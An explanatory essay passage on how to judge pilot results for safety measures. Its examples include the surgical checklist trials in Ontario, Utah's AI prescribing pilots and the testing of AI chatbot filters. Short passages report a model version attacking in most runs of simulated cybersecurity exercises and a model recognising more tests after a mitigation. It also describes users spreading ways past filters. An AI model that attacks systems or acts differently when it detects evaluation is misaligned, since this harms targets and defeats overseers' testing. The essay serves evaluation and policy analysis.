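Governments quickly began promoting the checklist. According to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes by the time the results came out. Ontario, home to one of the eight hospitals, required all its hospitals to publicly report their use of the checklist from July 2010.

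*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by the surgeon David Urbach and colleagues, then compared the three months before each Ontario hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds ratio (the odds of death afterwards divided by the odds before) was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Complications barely changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%.

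In a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues concluded that checklists "were not effective in Ontario". The data don't support a conclusion that strong. An odds ratio of 0.80 would mean about 150 fewer deaths among the operations in a three-month period, a large benefit from a one-page checklist, while a ratio of 1.03 would mean about 20 more. The study had 80% power to detect a fall in deaths of about 14%, but only about 40% power to detect a fall as small as the one it found.

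Urbach and colleagues also point out that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. This is very weak evidence, because the average hospital had only about eight deaths in each period.

Ontario's result rules out an effect as large as the pilot's, at least for the way Ontario introduced the checklist. The pilot's odds ratio was about 0.53, far outside the Ontario interval.

### Why deaths fell so much less in Ontario

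Many Ontario teams may not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in 92% to 100% of operations, but such reports are unreliable. Hospitals in Alberta, another Canadian province, also reported nearly universal use. According to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*, auditors who watched operations there found that teams had completed the checklist properly in only 41% of them.

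A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

> fall in deaths = share of operations with proper use × fall in deaths where teams use it properly

If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when teams use it as they did in the pilot, and 41% of Ontario's operations met that standard, deaths would fall by about 19%, which is just inside the confidence interval for Ontario. The observed fall of about 9% would fit proper use in about a fifth of operations. It would fit equally well if every team used the checklist properly and it prevented only 9% of deaths. Nobody measured actual use in Ontario, so readers of the study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

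Atul Gawande, the senior researcher on the pilot, attributes Ontario's weaker result to weak use of the checklist and the short study window. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he notes that Ontario's programme had no team training, and that deaths took three months to begin falling in a programme at American veterans' hospitals. But the pilot's researchers started collecting data in the first week of use and still found that deaths almost halved. A short window can explain the difference only if adoption was much slower in Ontario, as it may well have been.

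Ontario's patients were also at lower risk. Their death rate before the checklist was below the pilot's rate after it, partly because the Ontario study included many minor operations, such as eye surgery. Lower risk alone would make the fall smaller in percentage points, but it would not change the odds ratio much if the checklist prevented the same proportion of deaths everywhere. It can explain Ontario's weaker odds ratio only if a smaller share of Ontario's deaths was preventable. The pilot gives some sign of this, since deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, though the second fall was not statistically significant.

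Finally, the pilot may have overstated the effect because it was a before-and-after study without a control group. Urbach and colleagues argue that halving deaths is implausible because earlier research suggested that far fewer than half of surgical deaths were avoidable even with perfect care. This is a good reason for doubt, but the Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so a background trend could have contributed to the small fall it found or masked a larger effect.

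They also criticize studies that count only patients with completed checklists. Teams often skip checklists in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so such studies make checklists look better than they are. Haynes and colleagues avoided this problem in the pilot by enrolling consecutive patients whether or not their teams completed the checklist.

The most important reasons for the difference are probably that the pilot overstated the effect and that use in Ontario was weak. Gawande reports that deaths fell 18% relative to controls at the 74 veterans' hospitals, where staff had a day of training. That is much less than the pilot's 47% but compatible with the Ontario interval. If the true effect in well-equipped hospitals is around 10% to 20%, the pilot and the Ontario study conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

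### The debate in the BMJ

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* is a 2019 debate in the medical journal BMJ between critics and supporters of the checklist. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick answered yes, arguing that studies of whole populations had found no effect on deaths, whereas studies of selected hospitals or patients had found large ones. In South Carolina, for example, deaths did not fall across the state, but they fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme. Hospitals that complete such a programme probably differ from the others in many ways. The only published randomised trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and it excluded patients whose teams had not complied with the checklist.

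Haynes and Gawande answered no, relying most on evidence from Scotland, which introduced the checklist over several years with local champions and continuous monitoring. Surgical deaths there fell by 36.6%, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review. Deaths among non-surgical patients did not fall similarly, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a larger national safety programme, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of any other changes to surgery.

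The two sides partly agree. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using checklists because they improve teamwork. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from the training around it, and that the teams most capable of improving are the most likely to use it well. They differ mainly over what they are judging. A ministry that plans only to require the checklist should give most weight to the Ontario results. One that also plans to pay for training, local leaders and audits can reasonably expect a larger benefit, but should count those costs.

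### Mechanisms and support factors

According to *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie, a good trial establishes that an intervention worked among its participants. To conclude that it will work somewhere else, one also needs to know that it can operate in the same way there and that the necessary support factors are present. A support factor is a condition of the setting that the intervention needs to produce its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light.

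One of Cartwright and Hardie's examples is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers advice and young children extra food. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved much less. Cartwright and Hardie suggest that this was partly because the advice often didn't reach the people in charge of the food. In many Bangladeshi households, men bought the food and mothers-in-law decided who ate it.

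Their argument can be turned into a procedure:

1. Write down how the measure is meant to work, step by step, from the first action to the reduction in harm.
2. List what each step needs.
3. Find out whether the new setting has each of those things, preferably by measuring it.

The table applies this to the checklist.

| Step | What it needs | The eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
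| The team stops and talks | Staff who take the pause seriously | Local leaders, management support and training | A mandate without team training; actual use unknown |
| The pause reveals an omission | Omissions that were common beforehand | Teams completed all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked for only 34% of patients | Many steps had been standard for years; nobody measured how often teams missed them |
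| The team corrects it | Equipment and medicines | Antibiotics and oxygen monitors available at every site | Almost certainly available |
| The correction prevents a death | Enough deaths that better care could prevent | 1.5% of patients died | 0.71% of patients died |

An official who had made this table in 2010 would have had good reason to expect a smaller effect in Ontario. They would also have known to measure, before the mandate, how often teams missed each step and whether they really stopped to talk. Alberta measured whether teams stopped to talk, but only after introducing the checklist. Its monthly audits, with results sent to each hospital, raised proper completion from 41% to above 90%. No published figures showed whether patients did better as a result.

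The more support factors an intervention needs, the less confident a reader should be that it will work in a new setting, even when each factor seems likely to be present. If it needs five factors and each has an independent 90% chance of being present, the chance of having all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The procedure can also identify places where a measure would do more than it did in the pilot. A hospital that usually gives antibiotics late has more to gain than one that rarely does. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery in many countries, found the greatest absolute benefits in less developed countries, where more patients died to begin with. Yet hospitals in the least developed countries used the checklist half as often as those in the most developed.

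The main objection is that people often don't know how a measure works. Researchers thought they knew why suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, but the drugs killed patients. It is also uncertain how the checklist works. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, distinguishes a direct route, such as antibiotics given on time, from an indirect one, in which the checklist improves teamwork.

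The pilot's data fit both routes. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as we would expect from the direct route. At a hospital in a rich country, teams completed all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this fall, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

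When the mechanism is this unclear, any list of support factors is guesswork, and another trial in a different kind of setting is more useful than a longer list. The procedure still helps in choosing that setting. If nobody knows whether the checklist helps hospitals that already complete the steps, the next trial should include some of those hospitals.

### How decision-makers weigh local evidence

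People who know a place can often see at once that a support factor is missing. Bau, Lowes and Montero (2025), in *Culture, Policy, and Economic Development*, found that World Bank projects were less successful when the manager's background did not match the project's location. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if local knowledge helps.

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) tested how much weight decision-makers give to local knowledge. They surveyed government officials from low- and middle-income countries and staff of international agencies, mostly at workshops on evaluation. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. The descriptions varied in the estimated effect and its precision, the study's method and location, and whether a local expert recommended the programme.

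In a working paper from December 2024, Vivalt and colleagues report that officials would accept an effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. They would choose a programme with evidence from another region over one with local evidence only if its estimated effect was at least 5.8 points larger. Both figures are about as large as the median effect of 36 programmes that paid families to send children to school, which was 5.1 points. But the estimates are imprecise. The standard errors were about 3 points in an earlier draft with similar figures, so the true values could be close to zero or above 10.

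Vivalt and colleagues left out researchers because too few attended the workshops, so the experiment can't show whether researchers would have chosen differently. The agency staff clearly preferred randomised trials and precise estimates. The officials showed no clear preference for either, though the sample was too small to rule out a preference.

American officials seem to care less about where a study took place. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, ran a similar experiment with 1,713 local government employees. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable local politics added 8.9 points, but the study's location made little difference. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.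 Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, so the participants may not be typical.

Spohn and colleagues also found that participants rated otherwise identical evidence as more trustworthy when the effect was large. This is a bad habit for anyone judging pilots, because many of the largest estimates come from small pilots run in favourable conditions.

### How much local knowledge should count

The right weight for local evidence depends on how much a measure's effect varies between places. Suppose a trial elsewhere estimated the effect with a known standard error. Its result may differ from the effect here because of sampling error, because that place was unusual, or because this one is:

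> typical prediction error = √(standard error² + 2 × spread between places²)

If a distant trial has a standard error of 1 percentage point and effects vary between places with a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical error in using its result to predict the local effect is √(1² + 3² + 3²), or about 4.4 points. The 3² appears twice because the effect in each of the two places can differ from the average. A small local trial with a standard error of 4 points would be a slightly better guide. If the standard deviation between places is only 1 point, the distant trial's typical error falls to about 1.7 points, making it a far better guide than the small local trial. An official who always prefers local evidence assumes that effects vary widely between places, which may be true of a training programme but not of a vaccine.

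Expert opinion is harder to weigh because it has no standard error. It is most useful when the expert names a specific support factor that someone else can check. For example, an Ontario anaesthetist could have pointed out that operating rooms had used oxygen monitors for decades, which would have been a good reason to expect little benefit from the checklist's oxygen monitor item. That fact would not have helped anyone judge whether patients received their antibiotics on time.

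The objection that "our hospitals are different" justifies correcting a pilot's result only if the person making it can say which step would fail. Nakajima, who studied how education officials choose between research findings, cites earlier work in which education leaders often dismissed research as irrelevant to them. They were presumably right sometimes, but the same objection would also let them ignore any result they disliked. Political views can also affect how officials judge evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* reports that conservative officials found evidence on cash transfers less persuasive even when it was strong, although strong evidence still affected support for policies.

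It helps to ask local experts for their objections before they see the result, and to ask how much each missing condition would reduce the effect. An expert who would have raised the same objection to a welcome result is probably making a valid correction to the evidence. The same test applies to people who defend a measure after a disappointing result. Gawande's claim that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist is plausible, and an audit like Alberta's could have tested it. Without an audit, someone could explain away any checklist's failure in the same way.

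### Why results about AI mitigations age quickly

A hospital that adopts the checklist today gets the same 19 items that the pilot tested, but a company that adopts a chatbot filter may attach it to a different model, sell the product in another country, and connect it to software that did not exist during the pilot. Each change can remove a support factor that helped the filter work in the pilot.

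| What changes | How the filter's effect could change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model may word harmful answers in ways the filter does not recognise, or know more that is dangerous | The same requests on the new model, with and without the filter |
| Language | A filter trained mostly on English may miss harmful answers in other languages or block harmless ones | Requests by native speakers, with graders who speak the language |
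| User group | Children, beginners and specialists ask for different things, and the same answer may harm one group and not another | A sample of the new users |
| Surrounding software | The model may read documents or operate other programs while the filter checks only the chat | The complete product |

Versions of the same model can behave very differently. In the simulated cybersecurity exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked in most runs and Mythos 5.1 in almost none. A mitigation that prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks would have had almost none to prevent in Mythos 5.1.

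For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials of how AI access affects what people can do. One described a model that began refusing more requests partway through the study, after an update that removed the researchers' access to the earlier version. Changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or add-on tools can have the same effect and are often unannounced. Several also said that users' skill affects the result and keeps changing. People who repeated a trial six months later would probably be better at using AI.

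These interviews show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The practitioners came mostly from American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. But trial timetables suggest that the problem is common. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, examined 741 registered trials involving AI and found an average planned length of 11.3 months. Leading developers release new models so often that a trial of that length spans more than three model generations.

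Kelly and colleagues advise fixing the model version for the whole trial. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the trial may end with a precise estimate for a model that nobody uses any more. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can instead let the model change, provided that it changes for all participants at the same time. The comparison is still fair, but it estimates the effect of a changing product over the months of the trial, which may be closer to what a company or government wants to know.

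A developer can easily repeat some parts of a pilot, such as running the same test requests on every new version with the mitigation on and off. If the results stay similar, an older trial with users is more likely to still be a fair guide, but if they change sharply, the developer needs a new trial. CGD also suggests adding a third group to trials and giving it a version that is feasible at scale, such as a cheaper model or one that works on most phones. This would show in advance how much of the effect depends on the best available technology.

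One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users can perform a task with AI now from how well they could perform it after a few years of practice. A pilot can measure only current performance, but a decision to release a model may depend on how well users could perform after that practice.

### How people adapt to a measure

People change their behaviour in response to a safety measure, and a short pilot may end before these changes appear. Surgical teams may get more benefit from a checklist as they practise using it, and Gawande reports that deaths at the veterans' hospitals continued to fall for a year. But the benefit may also shrink if staff start to tick boxes without stopping to talk, or if users who know that a chatbot has a filter check its answers less carefully.

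A small pilot gives few people who want to cause harm the chance to look for weaknesses. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way round a filter in a given month. In a one-month pilot with 10,000 users, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone would find one. After a release to 10 million users, about 100 people would find one in the first month.

People who find a way past the filter can also tell others how to do it. If a filter stops 95% of harmful attempts in the pilot, 5% succeed. If 30% of the people it would have stopped later learn a working method from someone else, the share that succeeds rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 34%. The pilot's figure was correct when the developer measured it, and the filter has not changed since.

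Developers can partly anticipate how attackers will adapt by paying independent testers to look for weaknesses before release, with enough time to learn from failed attempts. Real attackers may still be more numerous and more persistent. It also matters how quickly the developer can repair a weakness, which the pilot's organisers can measure by recording the time from each discovery to its repair. Adaptation may be manageable for a filter that the developer can update within hours. For a measure that takes years to change, such as a safety standard built into equipment, the effect in the first month is a much poorer guide to the effect over its lifetime.

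## Deciding whether to expand, test again or stop

Whether to expand a measure depends on how likely it is to work, what would be gained if it does, and what would be lost if it doesn't. Two officials can each conclude from a pilot that a measure has a 45% chance of working and reasonably make opposite decisions. One might be adding a chatbot filter that engineers can switch off in a minute, while the other would have to rebuild every hospital's operating theatres.

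### How likely success needs to be

Suppose that expanding a hospital checklist gains 6 units if the checklist works and loses 4 if it does not. A unit might be £1 million, with a value placed on each injury avoided. If p is the probability that the checklist works:

> expected gain = 6 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 10 × p − 4

This is positive when p is above 40%. More generally:

> threshold probability = loss if it fails ÷ (gain if it works + loss if it fails)

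In the earlier example, a reader's probability that the checklist works rose to 45% after a success in a favourable pilot and to 87% after a success in a neutral one. The expected gain from expanding is 0.5 units in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Expanding is worthwhile in both cases, even though the checklist is more likely to fail than to work in the first.

The threshold is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If the hospital forgot to count staff time and the true loss from a failure is 8 units, the threshold would be 57%, and 45% would no longer be enough. The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, such as patients who avoid an injury and taxpayers who pay for the training. Some people will reject the calculation for that reason, but they still have to decide how much loss to one group is acceptable for a gain to another.

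### Measures that are easy to undo, and measures that replace a safeguard

If a developer can withdraw a filter after a month, a failure might lose only 0.5 units. With a possible gain of 6 units, the filter is worth trying if its chance of working is above about 8%. For a permanent change with the same possible gain that would lose 24 units if it failed, the threshold is 80%. A promising small pilot is enough reason to try the filter, but not to make the permanent change.

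A measure is reversible in practice only if someone would notice it failing and has the authority to withdraw it. If nobody checks a filter's results for a year, the developer could rely on a failing filter for that whole year. Some steps can't be undone at all. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't get the copies back.

The decision also depends on whether the measure adds to an existing safeguard or replaces it. Suppose pharmacists catch 900 of every 1,000 prescription errors, and a new AI check would catch 80% of whatever errors it sees.

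| Arrangement | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 100 |
| Pharmacists, then the AI check | 20 |
| The AI check alone | 200 |
| Pharmacists and an AI check that doesn't work | 100 |
| An AI check that doesn't work, alone | 1,000 |

If the AI check is useless, adding it wastes money, but replacing the pharmacists with it would let the errors they now catch reach patients. Evidence strong enough to justify adding the check may therefore be far too weak to justify replacing the pharmacists. Adding the check also carries a risk, because pharmacists may rely on it and become less careful. If they caught only half the errors themselves, 100 would still reach patients and the hospital would have gained nothing.

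### When another trial is worth its cost

A decision-maker who knew for certain whether the checklist worked would expand it only if it did. With a 45% probability that it works, this would yield 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 units on average, or 2.2 more than expanding now. This difference, called the value of perfect information, is the most that any further test could be worth.

Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. The last column of the table shows the value, before subtracting the pilot's cost, of a second neutral pilot that would succeed 80% of the time if the checklist works and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

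| Probability that it works | Expected gain from expanding now | Value of perfect information | Value of a second neutral pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.30 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| 87% | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

At 87%, the second pilot isn't useful because it can't change the decision. Even a failure would lower the probability only to about 58%, still above the 40% threshold. At 45%, a failure would lower the probability to about 15% and prevent a likely mistake. Another trial is therefore most useful when the current probability is close to the threshold and the trial is informative enough to move the probability across it.

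These figures assume that the pilots' results are linked only by whether the checklist works. A second pilot run under the same favourable conditions as the first would probably succeed for the same reason.

Delay reduces the value of a second pilot. Suppose the gains and losses from expansion build up evenly over ten years and the pilot takes one. At 45%, the pilot's value falls from 1.55 to about 1.35. If the measure is a chatbot filter that will be obsolete in two years, a one-year pilot takes up half of the filter's useful life, and the pilot's value falls to about 0.5. Decision-makers can avoid much of this loss by expanding in stages and choosing at random who gets the measure first, so that they learn from the expansion itself.

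A pilot may also show that the measure needs changing. According to *Small studies, big decisions*, by Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues, whether the changed measure needs a new pilot depends on how much it has changed, particularly in ways that affect its results or how easily people can deliver it. Rewording a checklist probably doesn't require another pilot, but having ordinary nurses deliver it instead of its inventors probably does.

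### Setting progression criteria

Progression criteria are thresholds, set before a pilot, that determine which results lead to expansion, revision or stopping. Beets and colleagues offer no formula for them, and conclude that sufficient evidence "will always remain in the eye of the beholder". That is a good reason to write the criteria down early, because the team that designed the measure is usually among those judging the evidence.

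To set them, organisers can start with the smallest effect that would justify the cost. The company that tested a chatbot filter in the first section might decide that the filter is worthwhile if it spares at least 1 user in 100 from a harmful answer. Its criteria could then be:

| Decision | Fall in the share of users who receive a harmful answer | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Expand, if both apply | The whole confidence interval is above 1 percentage point | Under 0.5% |
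| Revise or test again | Any other result | Any other result |
| Stop, if either applies | The whole confidence interval is below 1 percentage point | Over 2%, after one attempt to fix it |

The company estimated a fall of 3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.2. It would have to test again under these criteria, although its estimate was three times the minimum of 1 point. This is arguably too strict for a filter that is cheap and easy to remove, and the company could reasonably have chosen to expand on any estimate above 1 point. Either rule is defensible if the company bases it on its costs and chooses it before seeing the result.

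The criteria should specify a result that would stop the programme. Otherwise, managers can respond to each disappointing pilot by revising the measure and trying again, and a measure that does nothing will eventually appear to work by chance. If each pilot has a 5% chance of a false success, five pilots have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Managers also find it easier to agree to a stopping point before they have hired staff and made promises. A pilot that no result could stop is the start of a national programme, as the Individual Budgets pilots turned out to be.

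The main objection to fixed criteria is that unexpected things happen during pilots. A hospital shouldn't have to abandon a good checklist because a strike halved its use for a month. Organisers can depart from their criteria when this happens, as long as they publish the original criteria and their reasons for the change. Readers can then judge whether the organisers would have made the same exception if the result had been welcome.

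### A threshold of 250 prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In the first phase, physicians review every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, with the office's approval.

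The longest list of medicines in Utah's renewal pilots has about 200 entries, so 250 prescriptions could include little more than one of each, or be nearly all for a few common drugs. The office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, the heart drug that increased deaths in the CAST trial.

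A count of prescriptions doesn't measure how well the system performs, but the state has also published how often physicians agreed with its decisions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and 69% of its decisions to refer a case to a human. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so physicians agreed with about 85% of its decisions overall.

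The overall figure combines unnecessary referrals, which take up some of a physician's time, with unsafe renewals, which could injure a patient. Progression criteria should set a separate limit for each. Otherwise a company could reach its target by referring fewer patients, even if some of those it didn't refer needed a physician.

### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a bolder pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer health questions. The app then scores the acne and chooses from eight topical medicines.

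The legal basis is a 12-month agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The state agrees not to enforce certain rules on who may prescribe, and Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement states that it isn't an endorsement.

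HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the physicians' role shrinks in stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians review each prescription before it goes out, and the state requires two of them to approve it. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own, and physicians review all of them weekly. After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10% once a month.

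According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops". A hard stop is a patient whom the AI must not treat, such as someone who is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

The table shows the error rate at which each stage has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The calculations assume that each patient has one prescription, that reviewers recognise every error, and that the final stage covers 2,000 prescriptions a month.

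| Stage | Error rate it would probably reveal | Harms it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, reviewed beforehand | 3% or more | Rarer errors; anything the patient didn't mention and the photographs don't show |
| Next 400, all reviewed within about a week | 0.75% or more | The same, and reviewers find errors only after patients may have started treatment |
| Monthly sample of 200 out of 2,000 | 1.5% or more in any one month | Most individual errors, since 90% of prescriptions go unreviewed |

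By the rule of three, seeing no serious reactions in 500 patients would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%. In the final stage, an error that affected one patient in 1,000 would occur about twice a month, and the sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one. The sample is much better at detecting a widespread fault, such as a software update that makes the app misjudge dark skin.

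The requirement of no missed hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because its strength depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been stopped and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. If it caught all 50 among the first 500, the upper limit would be about 6%. The physicians also see only the information the patient supplied, so they and the AI could both miss a pregnancy that the patient doesn't yet know about.

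The 95% criterion works better. With 100 cases, a system whose true agreement rate is 90% would pass only 6% of the time, while one at 97% would pass 92% of the time. But the criterion measures agreement with a physician, not whether the system is right. In the Doctronic pilot, according to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians would agree on only 91% of acne cases, an AI as good as either of them would pass about 10% of the time. Nolla would then be tempted to define agreement loosely, for example by counting any two similar creams as a match.

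### What would stop the acne pilot

Under the state's rules for Nolla, a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores full physician review. This is a good rule for serious harms that people report. The office also says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". None of these responses automatically ends the pilot, although the office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. It would be better for the state to say now what result would lead it to conclude that AI shouldn't prescribe these medicines.

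The pilot will be more informative about errors than about benefits. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the office's director, Zach Boyd, as saying that Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients served and "any outcomes they've observed". There seems to be no control group, so these reports can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have with a physician, or whether the app leads some people to skip a visit at which a dermatologist would have noticed something worse. The state could test whether skin improves more by randomly offering some applicants an online appointment with a physician instead.

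For the first 100 patients, the AI adds to physicians' judgement. After that, it replaces their advance approval, so the standard of evidence should rise. Utah's lawmakers may come to agree. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft state law of November 2026 that would not count checking a sample, or checking after a prescription has reached the patient, as "meaningful review". Systems that rely on such checks could operate only under a temporary agreement such as Nolla's.

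The best argument for going ahead on this evidence is that failure would probably do little harm, so less evidence is needed. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that any AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine alone, but that objection is stronger for drugs that can do serious damage.

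The same argument does not justify letting Nolla expand to riskier treatments. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and told KSL that the company is exploring birth control. Success with acne creams would show that the app can follow a protocol, but a mistake with a hormonal drug could do far more harm, so the state should require new evidence. Discussing the Doctronic pilot, the legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a company might change its product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

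### How much proof to demand before acting on AI risk

Utah had to decide whether to let an AI system do more. Governments also have to decide whether to restrict AI systems that may be dangerous, and people disagree about how much evidence governments need before doing so.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding a high standard of evidence can delay regulation, as it did when tobacco companies called for more research into smoking. A company that controls access to its models can make evidence hard to collect, then cite the lack of evidence. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report on risks.

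Suppose a safeguard costs 4 units whether or not a danger is real, and would prevent 200 units of harm if it is. The safeguard is worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real is above 2% (4/200), so waiting until the danger is more likely than not would be a serious mistake.

However, others want stricter evidence, partly because this calculation assumes that the safeguard works. If the safeguard has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the threshold rises to 20%. People can also justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough harm. And plausible measures sometimes make things worse, as the heart drugs did.

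The laboratory trial of novices is a good example for this side, because its results fell short of what a virology benchmark had suggested. According to the METR essay, the result surprised most experts in the field and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. A government that had imposed a permanent restriction based on the benchmark alone would have overestimated what the benchmark showed.

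But good trials are slow. The essay reports that this one needed a team of four for more than a year. Money was less of an obstacle than finding capable staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost, and most of that was fixed, so testing another model on the same participants would have added little to the cost. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so requiring a trial like this before every release would in effect prevent quick releases. Some people would welcome slower releases, but they should argue for them openly.

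Running trials about twice a year, as the essay proposes, is reasonable only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, if misuse is unlikely. This approach is unsafe for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for a harm so severe that one case would be too many, so in those cases the company should have evidence of safety before release.

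The essay also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because a good filter takes months to develop. Using the filter early also lets developers reduce the number of legitimate requests it refuses. Companies should set progression criteria for the risk by deciding in advance which trial results would require them to switch a safeguard on.

The two sides resolve most of their dispute once they name a particular measure. A requirement to report serious incidents needs little proof because it is cheap, reversible and produces evidence, while a permanent ban on a type of research needs much more. They still disagree about how likely and how large the worst harms are, and pilots of safeguards can do little to settle that.

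### Questions to ask of a pilot report

The questions below start with those that most often settle the matter. An answer in the right-hand column is a reason to stop relying on the report for its main claim until someone supplies what is missing, but it doesn't show that the measure fails.

| Question | Answer that should stop the reader |
|---|---|
| What does the report claim? | It claims less harm, but the pilot recorded only whether people could deliver the measure |
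| What stands in for the counterfactual? | The same places earlier, especially if organisers chose them after a bad spell |
| How many independent people, places or prompts were there? | One site in each group, or hundreds of rewordings of a few prompts |
| How wide is the confidence interval? | The report gives none, or it includes both a large benefit and serious harm |
| Could the pilot have detected the worst harm? | It reports no incidents, but was too small to expect any |
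| Is the outcome the harm itself? | It is a proxy, and nobody has shown that changing it changes the harm |
| Who decided what counted as a success, and when? | The organisers changed the main outcome after seeing the data and don't explain why |
| Who delivered the measure? | Its inventors or other experts, who won't be there after expansion |
| Did participants know about the test? | People behaved differently under observation, or the AI model recognised more tests after the mitigation |
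| What does the measure need in order to work here? | Nobody can say, or the new setting lacks something essential |
| Does it add to existing protection or replace it? | It replaces a safeguard, and the only support is "no significant difference" |
| What result would have stopped the programme? | None |
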